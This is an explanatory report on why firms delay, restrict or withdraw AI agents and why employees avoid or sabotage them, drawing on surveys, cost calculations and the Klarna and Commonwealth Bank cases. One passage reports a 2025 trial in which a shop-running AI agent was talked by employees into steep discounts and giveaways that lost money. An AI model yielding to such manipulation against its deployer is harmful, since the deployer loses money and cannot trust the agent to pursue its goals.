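# Why organisations resist, misuse and undermine the AI agents they deploy

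## AI agents at work and the ways their use goes wrong

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions in software over many steps, such as editing files or sending payments, with limited human input. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, handle IT requests and process paperwork. The organisation that uses an agent is its deployer, which is often not the company that built the model. Interest rose quickly in 2025. In a McKinsey survey that summer, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, with a warning about hype and conflicts of interest.

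AI agents fail for technical reasons, which a large literature covers, but they also fail, or do less good than they could, because of what people in the deploying organisation do with them. A company may buy an agent and then forbid the tasks it would be useful for. Staff may ignore it, or run it to look busy. An administrator may give it access to every system, and the people meant to check its work may stop doing so. Researchers described several of these patterns decades ago in autopilots, ships and trains, and their terms still fit AI agents fairly well, with one or two changes.

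### What counts as an agent

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them by whether a language model directs its own process and use of tools. A tool here is any function the model can call to read from or act on another system. Staufer and colleagues needed criteria for choosing products for an index of 30, so they required autonomy, the ability to pursue complex goals, direct interaction with an environment, and generality. In practice, a system had to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own from a high-level instruction, and be able to change things on a computer as well as read them.

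The generality requirement is probably too strict for most company software, since an agent that only processes invoices might fail it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) suits the workplace better because it treats autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality as matters of degree. A narrow office assistant and a general-purpose system can then both be agents, with different profiles.

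A basic chatbot produces one output for each query, whereas an agent carries out a series of steps without direct human involvement (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). If someone asks a chatbot whether an invoice looks right, it replies with text, and a person still has to make any payment. An agent with the right access could pay the invoice itself. Staufer and colleagues note that chatbots often do harm when a person acts on their output, but agents can do harm directly. The distinction is less clear in actual products because twelve of the 30 systems in the index are chat applications with agentic tools attached.

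Agents also differ from ordinary automation. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed classification of agents, excludes traditional automation because it is not based on an AI model. A script that pays every invoice under $500 follows a rule somebody wrote, whereas an agent can read a supplier's email about a partial delivery and work out what to do next. Companies want agents for this ability, but it also makes the agents' behaviour harder to predict.

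*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in which Anthropic gave its model Claude a small office vending machine to run, with instructions to stock it, set prices and make a profit. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what employees liked. It also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and ended the month at a loss. Months later, with newer models and better oversight tools, the agent did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a PlayStation 5. These were 2025 models and the sums were trivial, but the employees who talked the agent into discounts gained at the shop's expense.

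### What a company has to supply

A hypothetical manufacturer uses an agent in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers. When an invoice arrives, the agent finds the matching purchase order and compares quantities and prices. If they agree, it can schedule the payment; otherwise, it passes the invoice to a clerk.

The agent needs instructions, which the company writes in ordinary language. These cover what the agent is for, how large a price difference it may ignore, and when it must stop and ask. The agent also needs accurate data. If the supplier file holds an old bank account number, the agent can match an invoice correctly and still send the money to the wrong account.

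An agent also needs tools and credentials. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user switches on a Drive tool, gives login details to a browser tool, or gives access tokens to a tool that runs code. Likewise, the invoice agent can schedule a payment because somebody gave it a login to the payment system. An agent's permissions are the systems it can reach and the actions it can take with its credentials. Security specialists have long recommended least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task requires.

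Finally, someone has to be accountable for what an agent does. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government's agency for the digital and media industries, advises deployers to give each agent its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Its rule of thumb is that nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

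The same framework distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, which people often confuse. Action-space is the range of things an agent can do, and depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far it decides for itself what to do, and depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An invoice agent that can read every file in the company and plans its own work, but can't change anything, has plenty of autonomy and a small action-space. One that can pay any supplier any amount, but must ask a clerk before each payment, has little autonomy and a large action-space. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement, in which a person approves every action, approves significant steps, approves only critical steps (such as payments above a set amount), or only observes and may audit afterwards.

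Dayos, a Singapore automation company, describes in the framework how it made these choices for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes. Dayos sells the platform in question, and its account gives the saving on software licences but no error rate, so it is better evidence of how a firm can divide requests between an agent and its engineers than of how well that division works.

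### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, one at the Catholic University of America and the other at Honeywell, sorted people's dealings with automation into four kinds:

- Use is the voluntary switching on or off of automation by its human operators.
- Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions.
- Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, often because its alarms go off falsely.
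- Abuse is what designers and managers do when they automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of two of these. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

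Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance "misuse", but in ordinary English a navigator who trusts the equipment too much is not misusing it. From here on, overreliance means accepting an agent's work or actions without the checking they need. Misuse has its everyday sense of using an agent in a way that defeats the organisation's purpose in deploying it, including using it only to meet a target.

Leaving an agent unused counts as disuse only when using it would help, and that can be hard to know. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, notes that access to a tool never guarantees uniform use. People may also drop an algorithm after minor mistakes, and sometimes they are right to do so.

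False alarms make this judgement difficult. Parasuraman and Riley blame them on designers who forget the base rate, meaning how common the dangerous condition is. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the invoice agent catches 99% of frauds but wrongly flags 2% of honest invoices. Out of 100,000 invoices, it flags 99 fraudulent ones and 1,998 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in twenty is real. A clerk who has checked a few dozen flags will be tempted to stop. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, finding a fraud takes about three and a half hours of work. That is worthwhile if the typical fraud runs to several thousand dollars, so ignoring the flags would be disuse, even if it seemed like common sense to the clerk.

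Abuse is the least quoted category, but it may matter most for organisations. A collision on the Washington Metro in January 1996 is a close example. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996). The transit authority had made automatic running the standard in all weather, and a November 1995 notice barred controllers from letting operators drive manually except in emergencies. On the night of the accident, snow made the rails slippery and trains began to overrun their platforms. One controller asked the control-centre superintendent several times for permission to switch to manual driving and, by the controller's account, was refused each time. At about 10:40 p.m. train T-111 slid past the last station on the line and struck an empty parked train, killing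 T-111's operator.

The NTSB attributed the probable cause of the accident to management and the board. They had imposed automatic running without understanding the incompatibilities in the control system, had not let control-centre staff use their own experience and judgement, and had failed to keep standby trains off the arrival track. The train operator played little part in the accident, because the job under automatic running was mainly monitoring.

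Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote the other two failures. If managers hand over a task without asking what is left for the human, they may leave someone monitoring a screen with no reason to pay attention. Lisanne Bainbridge noted in 1983 that the more a system does, the less ready its operator is to step in. So when an employee approves something foolish, whoever designed the job may share responsibility.

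### Who decides what

The decisions that shape an agent's use fall at three levels, and it helps to keep them apart.

The firm decides whether to deploy an agent and for which kinds of work. In IMDA's illustration, board members, senior executives and department heads make this decision and set goals, permitted uses and the approach to risk. Managers then turn the decision into working rules on how much they expect staff to use the agent, which systems it may access, and which of its actions a person must approve. Employees decide each day whether to use the agent and how carefully to read what it proposes.

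Real companies divide these decisions less neatly. IMDA assigns limits on data access to top leadership, agent design to product teams and baseline safeguards to security staff, but in a firm of thirty people one person may do all of it. The levels describe kinds of decision more than job titles. They matter because a choice at one level limits the choices below it. In Washington the controller wanted manual driving, with good reason, but could not choose it because of the earlier notice.

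People at the three levels can also want different things. A finance director who announced an agent to the board would like to see it in use. The head of accounts payable would like the monthly accounts to close on time. The clerk may want to go home at five or to keep their job.

### When a sensible act harms the firm

Parasuraman and Riley's categories largely leave out motive. That made sense for pilots, whose own lives depend on a safe landing, but an office worker who skips a check rarely bears the loss. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), which catalogues the risks of workplace agents, finds that the risks of full automation fall mainly on the organisation. Agents that do a task without a human in the loop account for 90.9% of its 485 financial-loss risks and 83.5% of its 744 operational failures. When agents assist people instead, the risks fall on the individual worker,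 mostly as a slow loss of professional judgement. These figures count risks, not losses that firms suffered, but they suggest how often the person who makes a choice about an agent will not be the one who bears the consequences.

An incentive problem arises when someone acting for an organisation gains from doing what harms it. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the principal is whoever delegates a task and the agent is the *person* who carries it out. The classic treatment is Jensen and Meckling's (1976) *Theory of the Firm*. *Theory of the Firm* argues that if both sides look after their own interests, there is good reason to expect that "the agent will not always act in the best interests of the principal" (quoted in Bocconi FinTech Lab's *Agency Theory*). In that sense, the accounts clerk and the chief executive are both agents of the manufacturer. Below, "agent"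 always means the software, and people are identified by their jobs.

In *Agency Theory*, a 1989 review of the field, Eisenhardt traces the problem to two conditions: the parties divide the work between them, and they have different goals. Both hold for the clerk who approves the invoice agent's payments. Suppose the clerk gets 40 payments a day and needs 90 seconds to read each one properly, or an hour in total. Suppose one payment in 2,000 contains an error that reading would catch, and each such error costs the firm $8,000. Skipping the reading then saves an hour of work worth perhaps $35 but costs the firm an average of $160 a day, or $4 a payment, so the firm should want the reading done. The clerk, however, gains the hour, bears none of the loss, and will typically go ten weeks before an error turns up. Pride in the work or fear of blame may keep the clerk reading anyway, so the arithmetic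 does not predict what any particular person will do.

Many bad decisions about agents don't benefit the people who make them. People get tired, or misjudge a system they have used for only a week. Training can correct a misjudgement, but it does little to change a choice that benefits the person making it. The two can look identical from outside, because an approval that someone thought about and one that someone clicked through may leave the same entry in the log.

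The invoice agent could go wrong in each of the ways described so far:

- Disuse: clerks who fear for their jobs go on matching invoices by hand, while the agent's correct matches sit unopened.
- Overreliance: a clerk approves every payment the agent proposes without opening the invoice, and the firm pays the same supplier twice.
- Use only to meet a target: a team whose manager counts agent runs has the agent match last month's invoices again, although the firm has already paid them.
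- Too much access: an administrator gives the agent the finance director's login, because a narrower account would take a week to set up, and the agent can now change suppliers' bank details as well as schedule payments.

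## Why firms delay, restrict or withdraw agents

The manufacturer has to decide whether to run the invoice agent at all, and on which invoices, before a clerk can ignore it or approve its payments unread. Many companies announce agents and then hold back from relying on them. They keep the agent in a pilot, a trial on a limited amount of work, or use it for only a few tasks in production (the live systems that customers and staff depend on). Some companies withdraw it. Holding back can waste a capable system or be a sensible precaution, depending largely on how much harm the agent's mistakes do.

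### How many companies rely on agents

Deloitte surveyed 501 senior business leaders in the US between April and June 2026. According to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), 42% of their organisations were testing small numbers of agents, 43% were expanding them across departments, and 15% had reached full production with several agents working together. These shares add up to 100%, so Deloitte probably left out companies with no agents, and the share of all companies in full production is presumably lower. Many of the organisations in full production use their agents for low-risk work that brings little return.

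Companies that sell agent software report higher numbers. CrewAI, which sells a platform for managing agents, surveyed 500 executives at large companies for *Agentic AI Reaches Tipping Point* (2026), and 81% said they had fully adopted agents or were scaling them up. The most comparable Deloitte figure is 58%. But only 65% of CrewAI's respondents said they already used agents, so either the 81% is a share of those users or some respondents counted plans as adoption.

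Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 919 senior leaders. Around half of their agent projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage, and people still verified seven in ten of the agents' decisions (ITPro's *Half of agentic AI projects are still stuck at the pilot stage*). The research firm Forrester similarly found in 2026 that three-quarters of enterprise leaders said they were adopting agents, but only a small minority used them in operations for anything beyond simple chatbots (ITPro's *Most enterprises are still unprepared to operationalize it*).

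Some companies that already run agents may be getting more cautious. VentureBeat asked such companies whether they let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated tests, without human review, or were preparing to within a year. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share saying yes fell from 75% in July to a smaller majority of 56% in August. Few companies rewrite their release rules in a month, so changed plans or a different mix of respondents probably explain part of the fall.

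### The firm's calculation

Suppose an agent is worth v to the firm each time it completes a task correctly. It makes an error with probability p, each error costs the firm L, and checking its work costs c per task. On average, deploying it pays when

(1 − p)v − pL − c > 0

Zero here means carrying on as before, with clerks doing the work.

Say the manufacturer handles 10,000 invoices a month, and each one the agent processes correctly saves $4 of clerks' time. The agent gets 2% wrong, a typical error costs $30 to fix, and spot checks cost 50 cents an invoice. The firm then gains $2.82 an invoice, or $28,200 a month.

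Now suppose that one of the month's 200 errors is a $60,000 payment to a criminal, who sent a forged invoice with a genuine order number but a different bank account. The other 199 errors still cost $30 each. The agent is still right 98% of the time, but the average loss per error rises from $30 to about $330, and the firm now loses an average of $3.18 per invoice.

| How the firm runs the agent | Value of correct work | Losses from errors | Checking | Net per invoice |
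|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot checks, ordinary errors only | $3.92 | $0.60 | $0.50 | +$2.82 |
| Spot checks, one $60,000 fraud a month | $3.92 | $6.60 | $0.50 | −$3.18 |
| As above, but a clerk phones the supplier before any payment over $20,000 | $3.92 | $1.20 | $0.80 | +$1.92 |

The last row assumes that 5% of invoices exceed $20,000, that a call takes ten minutes and costs about $6, and that calls stop nine frauds in ten. Restricting the agent this way beats withdrawing it or leaving it unrestricted. Phoning about every invoice would lose money, because the firm would spend $6 per invoice to save $4. Forrester calls the cost of making every agent action defensible to an auditor a "trust tax", and thinks it is currently too high for many companies.

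Rearranging the formula gives the highest error rate the firm can tolerate, (v − c)/(v + L). With spot checks and a $30 loss, the agent can be wrong about 10% of the time before it loses the firm money, but with an average loss of $330, the limit is about 1%. So a firm needs to know more than an agent's accuracy to decide whether to deploy it.

A pilot may not settle the matter either. If the fraud occurs once in 10,000 invoices, a pilot of 1,000 will miss it about nine times in ten, and the firm will then see only an agent that earns $2.82 an invoice.

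The calculation can also be biased against the agent, because clerks make mistakes too. If clerks paid the forged invoice half as often as the agent does, the firm was already losing about $3 an invoice to this fraud, and the agent with spot checks falls only 18 cents short of breaking even. Few firms know their clerks' error rate well enough to make this comparison.

Set-up and running costs also lead firms to delay or restrict agents. In Deloitte's survey, 67% of leaders named the cost and complexity of integration as a barrier. According to *From Replacement to Orchestration* (Boussaid, Heemskerk and colleagues, 2026), Uber's chief technology officer reported that charges for tokens, the units of text by which AI use is billed, had used up the year's AI budget before the middle of 2026. Such costs give firms a reason to cap token spending.

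### What keeps agents out of production

In practice a firm rarely knows p, and may have no cheap way to find it. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, looked at how this plays out in software development. They interviewed 16 practitioners from 12 companies, seven of them with more than 1,000 employees, for a little over 45 minutes each on average. They then placed each company on a six-level scale by the most advanced practice it had in production:

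- Level 0: individuals use their own AI tools.
- Level 1: the company provides AI assistants.
- Level 2: agents own limited tasks, such as reviewing code or analysing faults.
- Level 3: several agents pass work to each other under human direction.
- Level 4: agents build complete software from a description of what somebody wants.
- Level 5: agents monitor, repair and rewrite software by themselves.

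Seven companies were at Level 1, four at Level 2 and one at Level 3. Four of the 12 had built or tested something more advanced than they would put into production.

The interviewees' reasons fit the formula fairly well. Some cited the error rate. Agents did poorly on in-house programming languages and internal definitions that their training data barely covered, and they lacked access to knowledge scattered across departments. Companies that had to keep confidential data on their premises often had to run smaller, less capable models, which made this worse.

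Unpredictable output made it hard to establish an agent's error rate. An agent may respond differently to the same request, and although tests catch some faults in code, they don't show that the code does what somebody wanted. One company in a safety-regulated industry built a group of agents to assess the risks of malfunctions. It kept them experimental because safety work requires documented limits on a tool's behaviour, which nobody could provide for these agents.

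Checking the agents' work was the other large burden. All the Level 2 companies had a person do it, and one required two people for code review. Two interviewees said that for complex or niche tasks, writing the code themselves was faster than checking the agent's, so c was larger than v in the formula. Where checking was manageable, agents could help a great deal. One company with its own programming languages and hardware put several code-reviewing agents into production and reportedly cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours.

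Old computer systems and unclear accountability appear in many accounts of stalled projects, including earlier work by Hughes and colleagues that the study cites. The study's interviews support the point about old systems only indirectly, since the one Level 3 company had a single cloud platform and few old systems. Accountability was not among the four barriers that recurred in the interviews.

The study is small and relies on what people said about their own companies. The researchers recruited through professional networks, which favoured people who already knew about AI. A group whose member companies have an interest in the subject partly funded the work. The study is good evidence of the kinds of obstacle firms meet, but it can't show how common each one is.

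### Two companies that changed course

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began using an assistant built on OpenAI's technology for customer service in early 2024. After one month, Klarna announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna also reported that customers finished their errands in under two minutes instead of 11, repeat enquiries fell by 25%, and satisfaction scores matched those of human staff. It estimated a $40 million gain in profit. OpenAI published the same results.

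These were the company's own figures for a single month. They show v, the time saved, but a month is too short to show much of L, since a customer who gets a bad answer about a disputed payment may take months to leave. An average satisfaction score can also stay the same when one chat in ten goes much worse than before, if the other nine are simple and go slightly better.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality", as Fortune (2025) reports. This was his judgement, not a measurement, but it was an unusual admission about a system the company had promoted heavily.

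Klarna's reversal was modest. It began recruiting so that customers could always reach a person, and tried out a group of remote workers who could log in to work the way Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna still used through outsourcing firms (PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*). A spokesperson told Fortune that, apart from these freelancers, the company was still not replacing employees who left. ITPro reported that Siemiatkowski said the change did not necessarily mean mass rehiring.

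Automation at Klarna has grown since then. Siemiatkowski said in Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025) that by November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time staff and had saved $60 million. The company's headcount fell from around 7,000 in 2022 to about 3,000 in early 2026, and he expects it to drop below 2,000 by 2030 (Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*). Klarna now uses AI for routine enquiries and people for complicated ones. In November 2026 it opened a waiting list for an agent that shops, makes bookings and handles returns, though customers approve the email replies it drafts (Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings*).

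In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of which it planned to replace with an AI voice bot on its customer enquiry line (American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*). The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week (Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*), but union members said calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, complaining that the bank would not be open about call volumes.

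A reduction of 2,000 calls a week looks like a weak basis for cutting 45 jobs. It comes to 44 calls a week for each job, or about nine a working day. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the bank's contact centre was handling about 50,000 calls a day. If volumes were similar in 2025, the bot was removing less than 1% of calls, and an ordinary busy week could easily add more than that. The bank may have had other grounds for the cut, but in August 2025 it reversed the decision and apologised. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

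The bank also kept automating. Its current system sends simple questions to a chatbot, handles regulated matters such as fraud disputes through a fixed process, and refers customers to a person if they seem vulnerable. In August 2026 its chief executive, Matt Comyn, told investors that the bank had begun its first controlled pilot of agents across the whole business loan process, and that virtual messaging handled 86% of conversations from start to finish (Commonwealth Bank (2026)). That percentage does not measure how many customers got the right answer.

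A month earlier, hundreds of people who answered the bank's chats for Nutun, an outsourcing company in Johannesburg, had reportedly lost their jobs as AI took over more of the work (Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*, citing Bloomberg). The bank did not reverse that cut. The technology may have improved, but the 45 Australians also had a union that could take their employer to a tribunal, while Nutun's staff worked for another company in another country. The bank's decision to keep the cut therefore doesn't necessarily mean it had calculated this one better.

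Such reversals may be fairly common. The staffing firm Robert Half surveyed 2,000 US hiring managers, and 32% said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for it (IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*). Of those, 38% said the work had needed more human oversight or quality control than they expected. However, Robert Half earns money when companies hire, and one rehired role is enough to put a large company in the 32%.

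### Gartner's forecast so far

In June 2025 the research firm Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. It also complained that vendors were relabelling chatbots and assistants as agents, a practice it called "agent washing", and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did (Cyprus Mail, 2025).

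The 40% is a forecast with 13 months left to run as of December 2026, though people often quote it as if it had already happened. The surveys above don't test it, because they measure how far projects have got, not how many have ended. If half of agent projects are at the proof-of-concept stage, companies could still cancel or expand most of them. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank would not count towards the 40%, since both changed their staffing plans but kept their systems.

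Even if the forecast proves right, it would not show that agents are unusually disappointing. Informatica, a data software company, found in 2025 that fewer than two-fifths of AI projects of all kinds had reached production. Companies run pilots partly to find out which ideas to drop, so a pilot that shows an idea isn't worth its cost has served its purpose.

### Inertia or good judgement

One reading is that companies are slow and waste systems that could already help them. Boussaid and colleagues attribute the paralysis they see in most failed AI pilots to rigid structures and approval processes designed for human-paced work. Their evidence is thin because it comes from four interviews, three of them with co-authors of the paper. Deloitte's survey supports the argument better. Of the leaders surveyed, 72% cited the lack of a unified, accessible data foundation as a barrier, and only 31%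 expected to have rebuilt their processes around agents by 2028. Companies can fix scattered data, and until they do, their agents will make avoidable errors. Anthropic, which sells models, has also found that users give agents less autonomy than the models can handle.

The other explanation is that firms hold back out of good judgement, because they will have to pay for the agents' errors. If so, they should restrict agents most where mistakes are expensive or hard to detect. If the cause were inertia, restrictions would have little to do with the cost of errors. The evidence mostly fits good judgement. The companies that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues studied gave agents tasks whose output people could check before it spread. Deloitte's leading adopters stick largely to low-risk work, and Commonwealth Bank keeps people on the conversations where a bad answer could do the most harm.

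A calculation that was right in 2025 can be wrong a year later, because models improve and make fewer errors. A firm that rejected an agent after a poor pilot and hasn't tested a newer one is relying on an old error rate. It would be sensible to repeat the test every few months, at least for tasks where an error costs $30 and anyone can spot it.

Decision-makers' personal incentives also play a part. An executive who announces that AI will replace hundreds of staff gets the credit at once, while poor service harms customers and the remaining employees later. The risk of blame gives a cautious manager a reason to turn agents down. If the invoice agent pays a $60,000 forgery, the board will ask who approved it, but it will probably never ask who turned down an agent that, with a few phone calls, would have saved $19,000 a month.

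## Why employees avoid or sabotage agents

If the manufacturer adopts the invoice agent, its clerks decide every day whether to use it, and their considerations differ from the firm's. Using the agent well may make a clerk's day easier, but it also creates a record of which invoices didn't need a clerk.

### What a worker reveals by working faster

The sociologist Donald Roy described the same problem in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952), based on the eleven months he worked as a drill operator in 1944 and 1945. The operators earned a set price for each finished part, with a guaranteed hourly minimum. On well-priced jobs they could have earned much more, but they slowed down or stood about once they had made enough parts to average about $1.25 an hour. They expected that if anyone reported more, management would re-time the job and cut the price, and everyone would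 have to work harder for the same money. They also worked slowly on badly priced jobs, because even hard work would barely earn them more than the minimum.

So the same people held back for two different reasons. A clerk might likewise avoid an agent because it works too well or because it doesn't work well enough to be worth the trouble, and a manager who sees only a low usage figure can't tell which reason applies.

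Employees may avoid an agent because using it can put their jobs at risk. Suppose an agent takes over five hours a week of a clerk's dullest invoice matching, and the clerk answers suppliers' queries instead. The firm values that extra work at $35 an hour, or $8,750 over a 50-week year. The clerk prefers the new work too, and the switch is worth perhaps $10 an hour to them, or $2,500 a year. But the finance director can see from the agent's logs how few invoices need a person, which raises the clerk's chance of losing the job within the year from 5% to 15%. If losing it would cost the clerk $40,000, the added risk costs them $4,000 on average. Using the agent would therefore leave the clerk $1,500 a year worse off, so they keep matching by hand and the firm forgoes the $8,750 of extra work.

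The answer changes if the added risk is below about six percentage points. It also depends on what colleagues do. Roy's operators could hold their output down because nearly everyone did. If half the clerks use the agent, the finance director learns what it can do anyway, and the clerks who avoid it only make themselves look slow.

Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang, two Harvard Business School professors, think the main motive is a threat to professional identity, which a calculation like this misses. In Human Resources Director's *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over* (2026), Narayandas argues that people under this threat don't make an economic decision. They smile, agree and carry on as before, which the two call symbolic adoption. One of their examples is a recruiter who keeps the same title and salary but starts to wonder what their expertise is for, because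 an AI system now draws up the shortlist.

Yet Narayandas's historical example fits Roy's explanation well. Salespeople refused to enter their data into early sales software because doing so might expose how they won deals. Their refusal looks economically rational, because a salesperson whose methods are in a database is easier to replace. Both motives are probably common, and they call for different remedies. A job guarantee would change the clerk's calculation but do little for the recruiter.

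### What the surveys count as sabotage

Writer (2026), a company that sells a platform for AI agents, reported that 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, including 44% of Gen Z employees (roughly those born since 1997). Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 2,400 office workers between December 2025 and January 2026, but half were executives, so the 29% is based on the other 1,200.

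The survey included only employees who already used generative AI at work, so it leaves out anyone who refuses it completely. It also wasn't specifically about agents, which only 52% of employees used, according to Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026). Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) puts Gen Z at 20% of the sample. If that share holds among employees, the 44% figure for Gen Z comes from about 240 people and has a sampling error of about six points either way.

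The bigger difficulty is what counts as "sabotage". Expansión, a Mexican business magazine, gives the fullest list of the behaviours that Writer counted as sabotage, and ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* adds refusing to use the tools at all.

| Behaviour | What it usually amounts to |
|---|---|
| Entering company information into public AI tools | Unapproved use, often by keen users |
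| Using AI applications the company has not approved | Unapproved use, often by keen users |
| Ignoring company guidelines on AI | Unapproved use or refusal |
| Refusing to use AI tools or their output | Refusal |
| Refusing AI training | Refusal |
| Deliberately producing poor results so that AI looks bad | Deliberate damage |
| Tampering with performance metrics so that AI looks bad | Deliberate damage |

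Only the last two are sabotage in the ordinary sense of deliberately making an AI programme fail or look bad. A lawyer who pastes a contract into a public chatbot because the company's own tool is slow breaks a rule and may cause a serious leak, but is hardly resisting AI. A colleague who refuses to use either tool is resisting it, but openly and without damaging anything. The 29% includes both of them, along with someone who falsifies results.

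It is also unclear how Writer arrived at the 29% total. In the same survey, 35% of employees said they had entered proprietary information into public AI tools. That is on the list, so the share who had done at least one of the listed things should be 35% or more. At least 70 or so of the 1,200 employees must have reported doing it without being counted in the 29%, perhaps because their answers came from a different question.

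Writer's survey from the previous year, *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025), covered 800 US employees, and 31% admitted to sabotage. The most common behaviours were entering company information into an unapproved tool (27%), using tools the employer didn't permit (20%) and failing to report a known AI security leak (16%). About one in ten reported tampering with metrics, producing poor work on purpose, or refusing tools or training, though it is unclear from the wording whether that figure applies to each of these or to all of them together.

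If these figures are shares of all employees, and the 31% is everyone who did at least one of these things, then nearly nine in ten of the "saboteurs" had put company information into an unapproved AI tool, which means using AI rather than avoiding it. In the same survey, 35% of employees were paying for AI tools themselves because their employer didn't provide the ones they wanted.

The two surveys don't show a trend. A change from 31% to 29% is within sampling error, and the later survey also covered other countries. EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans* compares the 44% for Gen Z with 41% a year earlier, but the text of Writer's 2025 report gives the 41% for Millennials and Gen Z together.

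Complaints about the tools and the company's strategy were about as common as fear of replacement. In the 2026 survey, 30% of those who admitted sabotage said they did not want AI to take their job, 28% cited security problems, 26% felt that AI diminished their value or creativity, and 26% thought their company's strategy was badly executed (Angelo, 2026, *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*). ITPro adds that 20% said AI increased their workload. In 2025, when people could give several reasons, 28% complained of low-quality tools and only 17% said they didn't like change.

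Writer stands to gain from a large sabotage figure, because it worries executives and Writer's report recommends platforms like its own as the remedy. Writer's press release calls Workplace Intelligence independent, but Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* presents the survey as work for a client. This doesn't make the survey answers false, but it may help explain why such a broad category has a name as dramatic as "sabotage".

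Late in 2026 Gartner warned that companies could fail to recover half of their AI investments by 2028 if employees resist. People Matters, a human resources publication, reports the warning alongside the claim that 29% of employees have deliberately obstructed AI. The 29% figure comes from Writer, not Gartner, so the warning doesn't confirm it.

### Enthusiasm, information and private use

Gartner's surveys suggest that indifference is more common than hostility. Gartner (2025) found that 65% of employees were excited to use AI at work. But the share who both used AI actively and viewed it positively fell from 23% in early 2026 to 19% later, according to People Matters, while more than half of employees knew little about AI and used it little. Only 28% said they had received enough information to understand AI and what it meant for their work.

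In the first quarter of 2026, Gartner (2026) surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries. It found that 19% saved no time with AI, and that 88% of employees with access to their company's AI also used personal AI tools for work. Those who used both were 1.7 times as likely to report saving significant time as those who used only the company's tools.

Employees are usually said to use unapproved AI because personal tools are better, and that may well be right. Roy's machine shop study suggests they may also do so to benefit from AI without revealing how much of the job it can do. A clerk who finishes an hour early with a personal chatbot keeps the free hour, and the employer has no record of it. Unapproved use can also leave company data, and sometimes unregistered agents, outside the security team's view.

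### What staff did with real agents

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than the surveys to describing what avoiding an agent is like from day to day. The Google researchers studied an agent that colleagues had built and placed in more than 20 of the company's teams over five months. It could read a team's chats and documents, file bugs, schedule meetings and send messages unprompted. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams. The study still relies on self-reports, but the users were describing particular incidents with a working agent.

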